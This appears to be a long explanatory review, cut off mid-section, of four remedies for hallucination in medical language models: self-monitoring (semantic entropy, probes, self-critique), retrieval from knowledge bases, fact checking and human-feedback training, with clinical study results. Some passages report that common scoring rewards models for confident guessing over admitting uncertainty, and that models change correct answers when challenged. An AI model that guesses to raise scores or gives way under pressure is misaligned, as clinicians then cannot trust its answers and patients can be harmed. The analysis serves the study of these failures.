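# Four remedies for hallucination in language models and their adequacy for clinical use: self-monitoring, knowledge bases, fact checking and human-feedback training

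## What hallucination is and what a clinical safeguard must do

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on. It may be an invented journal reference, a wrong dose or a symptom the patient never reported, and it usually reads as smoothly as the correct sentences around it. In medicine, such errors can reach patients quickly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that two-thirds of American physicians now use language models.

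Four remedies are in wide use, and each acts at a different stage. During training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer the model towards answers that people prefer. Before the model answers, a search program fetches passages from a knowledge base, such as a collection of clinical guidelines, and adds them to the question. During the answer, self-monitoring looks for likely errors using the model's repeated samples, its internal signals or its review of its own output. After the answer, fact checking compares the finished text with a source, claim by claim. How well each remedy protects against errors depends first on where the errors come from.

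### How a model comes to state falsehoods fluently

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text isn't labelled true or false. "The usual dose is 5 mg" and "the usual dose is 50 mg" are equally good English, so only patterns in the training text can make one more probable than the other.

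Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper attributes such errors partly to pretraining and partly to the tests that developers use afterwards.

The part about pretraining turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, that someone has to sort. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

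error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold. For birthdays both subtracted terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, and because pretraining drives δ towards zero, so the result depends mainly on the sorting error. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows rules, which make it easy to sort good spelling from bad. Birthdays follow no such rules, so if a date never appeared in the training text, the sorting error rate is near one half. The formula then puts the error rate in writing near 100%, even if the training text contains no false sentences.

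For arbitrary facts of this sort, the argument gives an estimate of the minimum error rate. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. But rarity doesn't explain every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

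Many important facts about a patient are arbitrary in the way a birthday is. A model can't infer the patient's drug allergy or this morning's potassium level from patterns in medical writing, and its training text almost certainly contains neither. It has to get such facts from the record, which someone must give it.

### Why later training leaves guesses in place

Hallucination is avoidable, because a program can always output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and gave no answer to anything else. The bound applies to models whose probabilities still match their training text, but developers train models further after that stage. The second part of the argument explains why this later training has not eliminated hallucination.

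Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little. OpenAI illustrates the effect by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

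The proposed solution is to tell the model, in the question, how many points a wrong answer loses. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so declining is better. At 95%, the expected score is +0.5.

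In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive to guess on four leading models of late 2025. They added a simple check in which the model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from about 28% to about 9%, but right answers also fell from 71% to 61%, so the safer version looked worse on an ordinary scoreboard. The same happened with the other three models. When the questions stated penalties of three or nine points for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. That last result is the most worrying for clinical use, since a doctor would often want better than 90% certainty.

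The experiment shows that common scoring rules penalize caution, but not that developers have held back safer models for that reason. OpenAI did release the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy.

### Three ways to fail a patient

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exam-style case in which a woman 28 weeks pregnant has fever and chills, and her doctors are testing for Lyme disease. A model recommended tetracycline, which contradicts medical knowledge because amoxicillin is the safe and effective treatment in pregnancy.

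A standard treatment can be wrong for a particular patient. Kim and colleagues describe a model that recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a patient whose chart records a severe penicillin allergy. Searching textbooks would not reveal the mistake, because amoxicillin is a standard treatment for many infections, but checking the patient's record would. The example is hypothetical, but real summaries also contradict the patient's record or add information that isn't in it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on the removal of clots from brain arteries, found hallucination rates of 23–25% in four models. The most common error was naming the wrong side of the body, and one summary described a successful procedure as a failure.

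An omission is harder to detect than a false statement. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a plan for a simple urinary infection should include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A reply that names only the antibiotic is incomplete, but checking each of its sentences would find no errors.

Omissions need to be counted separately from hallucinations because they are common and differ in severity. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 model-written notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians marked 1.47% of the sentences in the notes as hallucinations and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts as wrongly left out. An error was "major" if it could change diagnosis or treatment. Although 44% of the hallucinations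 were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

Wu and colleagues tested models' advice on 100 cases built from real requests by general physicians to specialists. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and here too omissions made up most of the severe errors, at more than 80%. That share may be somewhat high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. But *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test with a language model as grader, also scored harm from omission above harm from wrong advice in all six models it covered. The MediHall severity scale, described in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), puts an omitted disease and an invented one in the same worst class. A single rate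 on such a scale cannot show which of the two errors a remedy has reduced.

A statement can also be true without being supported by its source. Suppose a note records "no fever" although nobody asked about fever. The patient may well have no fever, but the consultation does not support the statement, so it is a hallucination under the rule that Asgari and colleagues used. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats a mistaken diagnosis from the record is supported but false. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

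The theory of hallucination mostly avoids the problem of errors in the source documents. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, from which the argument about rare facts grew, a statement counts as a fact because it belongs to the body of documents, as *Innovation* (2026) observes. The 2025 proof assumes that the training text has no errors, so anything false is also unsupported. Hospital records can contain errors, so a safeguard that compares an answer with the record tests only whether the record supports the answer, and it will pass answers that repeat the record's mistakes.

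### Calibration and AUROC

Many safeguards attach a number to each answer, either a confidence that it is right or a risk that it is wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Later training can worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

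A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors, which are wrong answers that it gives high probability or repeats consistently. Among 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%, about five are wrong, and a doctor can't tell which five from the confidence score. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for detecting errors. If it is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence, the score is accurate but is the same for right and wrong answers.

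AUROC measures how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, since only the order counts, but it would make calibrated scores too low.

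A detector's user has to choose the score above which it flags an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in this example catches one wrong answer, misses the other and flags one right answer. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones catches 40 errors, misses 10 and raises 190 false alarms. Those rates are possible with an AUROC of about 0.88, yet only about one in six of the 230 flags shown to a clinician would mark an actual error.

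### Five questions for any safeguard

A headline figure such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" leaves most of this out. Five questions bring it back in.

1. Which errors does it target? A comparison with guidelines could catch the tetracycline, but it would miss the penicillin allergy unless it also used the chart.

2. How many errors does it miss at a usable setting? A usable setting is one at which the staff can deal with all the flags. An AUROC averages over every setting, including many that no hospital would choose.

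3. How many false alarms does it raise? Each one takes time from patients, and Kim and colleagues warn that checking model output already adds to clinicians' work.

4. Who acts on a flag? The usual answer is the physician, whom developers expect to review every output. Wu and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, both work against careful review. Physicians may also pass over good advice. In their randomized study of 101 physicians, many left appropriate recommendations from the model out of their own plans.

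5. Did anyone test it on clinical data and record the severity of harm? Usually not. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies: two tested the model on data from outside the original institution or population, and one analysed risks to patients. Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies of remedies and could not pool the results, because the designs and outcome measures differed too much. Severity matters because an average can hide it. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted risky phrases, such as instructions to start or stop a treatment, in replies from three small, older models of one family. The largest gave such instructions in 31% of its replies and the middle one in 2.5%. The count covers wording only, and some of those instructions may have been correct, but a wrong "stop taking it" can injure someone in a way that a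 wrong date of discovery cannot.

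## Self-monitoring: semantic entropy and self-critique on medical questions

Self-monitoring is the easiest of the four remedies to add to an existing model, because most versions need no outside source to check against. Some versions only give each answer a risk score, while others also have the model rewrite its answer. Both can work only if there is some sign when the model is about to be wrong.

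### How semantic entropy works

A model picks its tokens partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. It will therefore usually word its answers differently if asked the same question ten times. Differences in wording alone, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", matter little, but differences in meaning suggest that the model is guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a score that counts only differences in meaning.

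The model first answers the question several times, usually ten, at a fairly high temperature. A second program then sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing, using a test of mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a group if each entails the other. The program reads the answers together with the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as replies to a question about France's capital. In the main experiments this second program was itself a language model, GPT-3.5. The last step is to compute

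semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the probability that falls in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version works out p from the probabilities that the model gave to the sentences in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the fraction of answers in the group. It performs about as well, and it needs nothing from the model except its answers.

Suppose a doctor asks for the usual starting dose of a drug. Six of the ten answers mean 5 mg a day, three mean 10 mg and one means 50 mg. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

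−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different doses would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, and ten identical doses would give 0.

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. The score would still be 0.90 if the three doses were 5, 5.5 and 6 mg, although a tenfold overdose is far more dangerous than a rounding error. More seriously, if the right dose is 5 mg and all ten answers are 50 mg, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

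Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. The method isn't meant to detect errors that a model repeats consistently, perhaps because it learned a common misconception or its reasoning is systematically flawed.

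The researchers tested the score on five sets of questions, one of them biomedical, with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording alone and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true. The AUROC covered every kind of wrong answer, including consistent ones, so arbitrary guesses must have made up a large part of these models' errors. But the researchers had made guessing more likely by withholding the passages that came with some of the questions. With the passages, the models made too few errors to study.

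Grouping answers by meaning is difficult. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The program put these in different groups and therefore flagged a correct answer. Medical answers raise the same difficulty, since "low-dose aspirin" and "aspirin 75 mg" may or may not count as the same advice.

Long answers need extra steps, because two good paragraphs on one subject may cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers broke each text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies for each claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the method can't detect omissions, because it scores only the claims in the text.

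### Obstetrics exams

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on GPT-4o's answers to questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so they are unlikely to have been in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers turned the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and removed those that depended on images or tables. They then asked GPT-4o each of the remaining 1,670 questions ten times. They compared semantic entropy with perplexity, a standard measure that is low when a model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote.

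GPT-4o answered about half the questions correctly. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity. It outperformed perplexity on both the first part of the exam, which mostly tests knowledge (0.77 against 0.66), and the second, which focuses more on clinical reasoning (0.73 against 0.59). Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.71, as expected, because answers that vary less reveal less of the model's uncertainty.

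For these figures, a language model judged which answers were correct. Three specialists then checked 105 questions by hand. With their verdicts as the standard, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for semantic entropy and fell to 0.57 for perplexity.

The 0.76 is safer to quote than the remarkably high 0.97, because the specialists' verdicts are not very consistent with each other. When all ten answers fall into one group, the answer with the lowest perplexity is in that group, so the group and the answer should be right equally often. But the specialists marked the group's meaning correct for 90% of these questions and the lowest-perplexity answer correct for only 57%. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from how the specialists recorded their verdicts. They also found that the program had grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of the questions.

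The 90% corresponds to 19 of 21 questions. On the other two, GPT-4o's ten answers to each question formed a single group, and the answer was wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that roughly one in ten of the answers that looked safest were confident errors.

### Results by specialty and type of question

An average AUROC can hide large differences between fields of medicine. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties and sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. The questions were multiple-choice, so answers were easy to group by the option chosen.

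Semantic entropy was the best method overall, but its performance varied widely between models. In a run at temperature 1.0, its AUROC ranged from 0.665 for Mistral-7B to 0.898 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered only 42% of the questions correctly but reached 0.868, because its repeated answers to a question tended to differ in meaning when it was wrong. Some larger models made fewer errors, but semantic entropy detected those errors less reliably.

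The uncertainty scores worked least well on the types of question that were hardest for the models. The hardest type was questions about procedures and operations, on which a medically trained model, OpenBioLLM-70B, had the highest accuracy (71.5%) but the worst calibration and the worst separation of right answers from wrong ones. In paediatrics, the most accurate model was right about 89% of the time but was less well calibrated than another that was right about 85% of the time. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one whose errors are harder to spot.

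Testoni and Calixto also tested semantic entropy on three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller ones. The models were accurate and well calibrated, but semantic entropy was surprisingly poor at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of time and computation, so the researchers looked for a simpler signal in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They measured the length of the working and counted the questions and the uses of "Wait" in it. A simple regression on these measures performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one answer per question. However, it first had to be trained on questions with known answers, and in the less common specialties it helped one of the two reasoning models much more than the other.

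They also tested conformal prediction, another way of expressing doubt. It returns a set of options instead of a single answer, and makes the set large enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. DeepSeek-R1's sets included the right answer 93.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's did so only 85.5% of the time and missed the target in every specialty tested, even though the model's semantic entropy scores had been good. Doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses, so a short set of options might suit them, but the target rate has to hold in their own specialty.

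### Abstention by threshold

A risk score protects people only if someone decides how to use it. The simplest policy is abstention by threshold, in which the system answers when the score is low and otherwise passes the question to a person.

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this policy on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered each question 15 times, and the system refused any question whose entropy was above a limit. The study used base-10 logarithms, so the drug-dose example would score 0.39. The system would answer it under the looser limit of 0.6 but refuse it under the stricter limit of 0.3.

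Without a limit, GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of the questions. With the limit at 0.3, it answered only 334 of them and was right on 76.3% of those. The filter removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones. About 79 wrong answers remained, nearly a quarter of the answers a radiologist would have seen.

Even with the filter, accuracy stayed low on the questions that matter most to a patient, those about what abnormality an image showed. GPT-4o answered 13.6% of these 125 questions correctly without the filter. The stricter limit left 11 of them, and it got four right. For GPT-4.1, the newer model, the limit left 31, and it got three right (9.7%). That was slightly below its 12.8% without the filter, so its consistency on these questions was no evidence that it was right.

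The method cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the 15 answers with one another, and took around six seconds when the calls ran in parallel. Wienholt and colleagues consider that affordable for daily clinical work. The refused questions may be a bigger burden, since a radiologist still has to answer all of them.

A hospital would probably want to choose an acceptable error rate first and then find the threshold that achieves it. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether semantic entropy can be used this way. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: general trivia, biomedical questions based on research abstracts, and medical exam questions rewritten without answer options. For each target error rate, they used one batch of questions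 to find the loosest threshold that met the target. They then applied that threshold to a fresh batch and measured the error rate among the questions the system answered.

The problem was questions with an entropy of zero, which made up a large share of the trivia set for Qwen3 4B and included both correct answers and confident errors. Suppose 40 out of 100 questions score zero and the model answers eight of those 40 wrongly. The system can refuse the other 60, but it cannot use entropy to tell the eight wrong answers from the 32 correct ones, so even the strictest threshold leaves an error rate of 20% among the answered questions.

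The researchers call this a risk floor, and it was clear when Ministral 8B answered the biomedical questions. Entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused almost everything. When the researchers set a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above it. Semantic entropy still had a fairly good AUROC of 0.811 for this model and these questions, because AUROC averages over every threshold, while meeting a strict target depends only on the answers the score rates safest.

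These models were small, and each test batch held only about 150 questions, so the exact height of the floor is uncertain. But any model that gives some consistent wrong answers will have a floor, whatever its size. A stronger model might make few enough of these errors for its floor to be acceptable, but that has to be measured for each model and each kind of question.

### Probes for correctness

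Phillips and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing a question and from which it computes its output. A correctness probe is a small statistical model, in this case a logistic regression, that estimates from these numbers the chance that the answer will be right. It uses the activations from just before the model writes the first token, so the system can refuse a question without generating an answer.

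The probe gave different scores to questions that all had zero entropy, and often gave the confident errors a higher risk. A second regression combined the probe's score with the entropy. For Qwen3 on trivia, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.844, the probe alone 0.888 and the combination 0.910. The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each could add information the other lacked.

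For Ministral on the biomedical questions, adding the probe lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.811 to 0.791, but also lowered the risk floor and brought the error rate closer to its targets, so comparing systems by AUROC alone would have favored the less safe one.

For Qwen3 on the biomedical questions, however, the combined score did worse than semantic entropy alone, missing its targets by an average of 39 percentage points compared with 20. No method was dependable on the medical exam questions, which the models got right only 17% to 23% of the time. Semantic entropy missed its targets there by an average of 41 points, and adding the probe didn't reliably help.

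Probes also lack the main advantage of self-monitoring, which is that it needs no outside judgement. Training one takes hundreds of answers already marked right or wrong. In this study, a language model marked them by comparing them with reference answers. A hospital would first need reference answers for its own kinds of question, and would have to train a new probe whenever it changed the model, because different models have different activations.

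Such a probe may not work as well on questions unlike those it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues had tested a similar regression on activations, and its performance dropped when the training and test questions came from different sets. A probe trained on cardiology questions might therefore do badly on obstetrics questions. A hospital that rents a commercial model may also have no access to the activations the probe needs.

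### Uncertainty in image questions

Probes and entropy scores would be most valuable where a model is weak, but Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* that uncertainty methods tend to fail there. They tested eight such methods, but no probes, on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about an image. The test covered 12 models and used 1,680 multiple-choice questions spread evenly over eight kinds of medical image.

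No method was best on every measure. A simple method, using the probability that the model gave to the letter of its chosen option, was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy was weaker here than on text, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.66.

The kind of image made more difference than the choice of method. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was right on 69.3% of questions about MRI scans, and its uncertainty scores were most useful there. On endoscopy and tissue slides it was right about a third of the time, and almost every method had an AUROC below 0.6. Many of the other models, though not all, also had more useful uncertainty scores on the kinds of image where they were more accurate.

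The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by between 12 and 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Uncertainty scores should have risen sharply if they worked as a safeguard, but they barely changed, and for some models they fell. Similarly, if a doctor gives a model a list that omits the true diagnosis, the model may pick a wrong one with its usual confidence.

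The scores did contain some useful information, since correct answers that had looked uncertain on the original question were more likely to turn wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the chosen option's probability predicted these reversals with an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers only added the "none" option, and 0.65 when they also removed the right answer. Fazla and colleagues see this as a way to find fragile answers during testing, but don't consider it reliable enough to use on individual cases.

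Artificial exam options differ from real practice, and the best of these models answered correctly less than half the time. More accurate models may well give better warnings, but the OpenAI models in Testoni and Calixto's tests showed that accuracy doesn't guarantee them. Training on human feedback can weaken semantic entropy further.

### Asking the model to check itself

Self-critique goes further than a risk score because it tries to repair the answer. The idea spread quickly in 2023, when researchers had models comment on their own drafts and revise them, or had several copies of a model debate an answer.

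The most structured version was chain-of-verification, which *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. The model writes a draft and a list of questions that would test the facts in it. It then answers those questions, compares the answers with the draft, and writes a corrected version. If a draft gave a drug's usual starting dose as 50 mg, one question might be "What is the usual starting dose of this drug?" An answer of 5 mg would prompt a correction.

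The same model does all four steps, and the method assumes that it can check its own work when given suitable instructions. Breaking the task up helps with some errors, because a model may make a mistake in a long paragraph and still answer a short, direct question correctly. But if it gives the wrong figure of 50 mg both times, the check confirms the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for engineering, where answers depend on detailed and changing information, as they do in medicine.

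*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can correct their own reasoning without outside help, and found that they struggled to do so and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reviews this work and reports that unaided self-correction lowered scores on every benchmark in the 2023 study. It also cites evidence that models couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, clear-cut cases, which is a likely cause of the lower scores.

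*Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answers lowered its performance, so asking a model to reconsider can itself do harm. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones may change either kind when questioned. If most of its answers were right at first, these changes can introduce more errors than they fix.

### Med-HEAL: self-critique on hospital records

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and self-critique helped on clinical material in a more recent test. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) used 962 questions about real patients' discharge summaries, the reports a hospital writes when someone goes home. The questions ask, for instance, which drugs the patient left with or how the doctors treated a fracture.

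To collect mistakes, the researchers first had BioMistral-7B, a small model trained on medical papers, answer all the questions. It got 348 wrong. Its accuracy dropped from 74% on questions with one discharge summary to 39% on questions with three. GPT-4o, which sorted the errors, found fabricated sources in only 5% of the wrong answers and incomplete reasoning in 82%.

They then built a procedure around these mistakes. A model answers a question and looks for the most important error in its own answer. If it finds none, the answer stands. If it finds one, the system searches the collection for a case with a similar discharge summary and shows it to the model as an example, together with the model's own diagnosis of the error. The model then writes a new answer, compares it with the original, and keeps the original if the new one seems worse. This comparison guards against the damage that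 earlier forms of self-correction did to right answers.

| Model | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9 | 85.9 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 94.1 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 92.8 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 98.0 | 0.07 |
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 0.11 |

All five models improved, and three of the gains were statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the procedure had no effect.) With five models tested, a stricter threshold of 0.01 would be reasonable, and only DeepSeek's gain would pass it. The "after" column also shows the procedure's best result for each model, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a hospital should expect.

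GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers corrected its scores for its own mistakes. They compared 100 of its verdicts with those of medical students and estimated that it accepted 95.4% of right answers and 15.4% of wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is then

(observed accuracy − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

so an observed 90% becomes about 93%. It is a sensible correction, but the 15.4% comes from two wrong answers out of 13. One more or one fewer would have moved all the figures in the table, and the formula assumes that GPT-4o grades every model's answers equally well.

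BioMistral made the most errors but gained little from self-critique. It could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so long discharge summaries left little room for instructions and examples. Despite its medical training, it also couldn't follow the instruction to look for its own mistakes, and often produced unrelated biomedical text instead. The procedure worked best for DeepSeek, which was capable enough to review an answer but still made many mistakes to correct.

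Even DeepSeek was wrong on about one question in seven afterwards. Liao and colleagues counted answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the remaining errors were harmless or dangerous.

### Why the critic shares the author's gaps

Med-HEAL seems to contradict the earlier finding that models can't correct themselves, but the tests differ in an important way, because the model in Med-HEAL had the discharge summary when it reviewed its answer. It can reread the list of discharge drugs and notice that the answer named metoprolol and lisinopril but left out warfarin. This takes careful reading but no knowledge that the model lacked when it wrote the answer. The procedure also used examples from past cases, although examples without self-critique did little.

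When an answer depends on what the model learned in training, self-critique adds no new information, because the model writes and checks the answer with the same parameters. By Kalai and colleagues' argument, the model can judge an arbitrary fact absent from its training text hardly better than chance. If the training text contained a common mistake, the model may do worse than chance, because the training that makes it likely to write the mistake also makes it likely to accept the mistake when checking.

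A second check is much less valuable than it appears when the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of errors would miss two of them. A reviewer with the model's own gaps that catches only 20% would miss eight, and readers might trust those eight more because they had been checked. Semantic entropy fails on the same answers, so using both methods adds less protection than their separate results suggest.

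A different model may be a better critic to the extent that its mistakes differ, but models learn from much of the same text and can share expectations about what is typical. According to the discharge summary in one Med-HEAL case, a medicine had caused a stress fracture of the patient's thigh bone, and surgeons had replaced the hip. BioMistral wrote that the patient had fallen and that surgeons had fixed the bone with a nail. GPT-4o correctly marked the answer wrong, but explained that such fractures typically need nailing. This explanation came from general medical knowledge and agreed with BioMistral's mistake about the operation. Only a comparison with the discharge summary, the kind of outside source that post-hoc fact checking relies on, could show that this patient had received a new hip.

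## Knowledge-base integration: retrieval from medical literature and guidelines

Unlike self-monitoring, a knowledge base can give a model facts it never learned, including guidelines and drug approvals newer than its training text. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which six leading models did consistently badly on questions about newly approved drugs. The usual way to connect a model to a knowledge base is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches passages from a document collection for the model to use in its answer.

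### How RAG answers a question

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital chatbot what dose of the antibiotic levofloxacin to give for pneumonia. The hospital's guideline recommends 750 mg once a day, or every other day if the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, is below 50 ml a minute. This patient's clearance is 30, but the doctor doesn't mention it.

Before anyone asks a question, staff choose the documents and a program splits them into passages called chunks. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, split about 360 pages of advice for surgical patients into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. Neighbouring chunks shared 128 tokens, so that advice at a boundary was less likely to lose its context. Chunks that are too small may separate the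 usual levofloxacin dose from the exception for patients with poor kidney function. If chunks are too large, each covers so many subjects that the search can't pick out the relevant one.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Kim and colleagues used MedCPT, an embedding model trained on search logs from PubMed, the main database of medical articles.

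When the doctor's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The search program usually compares it with each passage by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The program ranks the passages and keeps the best k.

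Similarity in meaning can overlook an exact term that matters, such as the name of a drug. Prabha and colleagues therefore added the overlap in keywords:

score = 0.4 × similarity in meaning + 0.6 × keyword overlap

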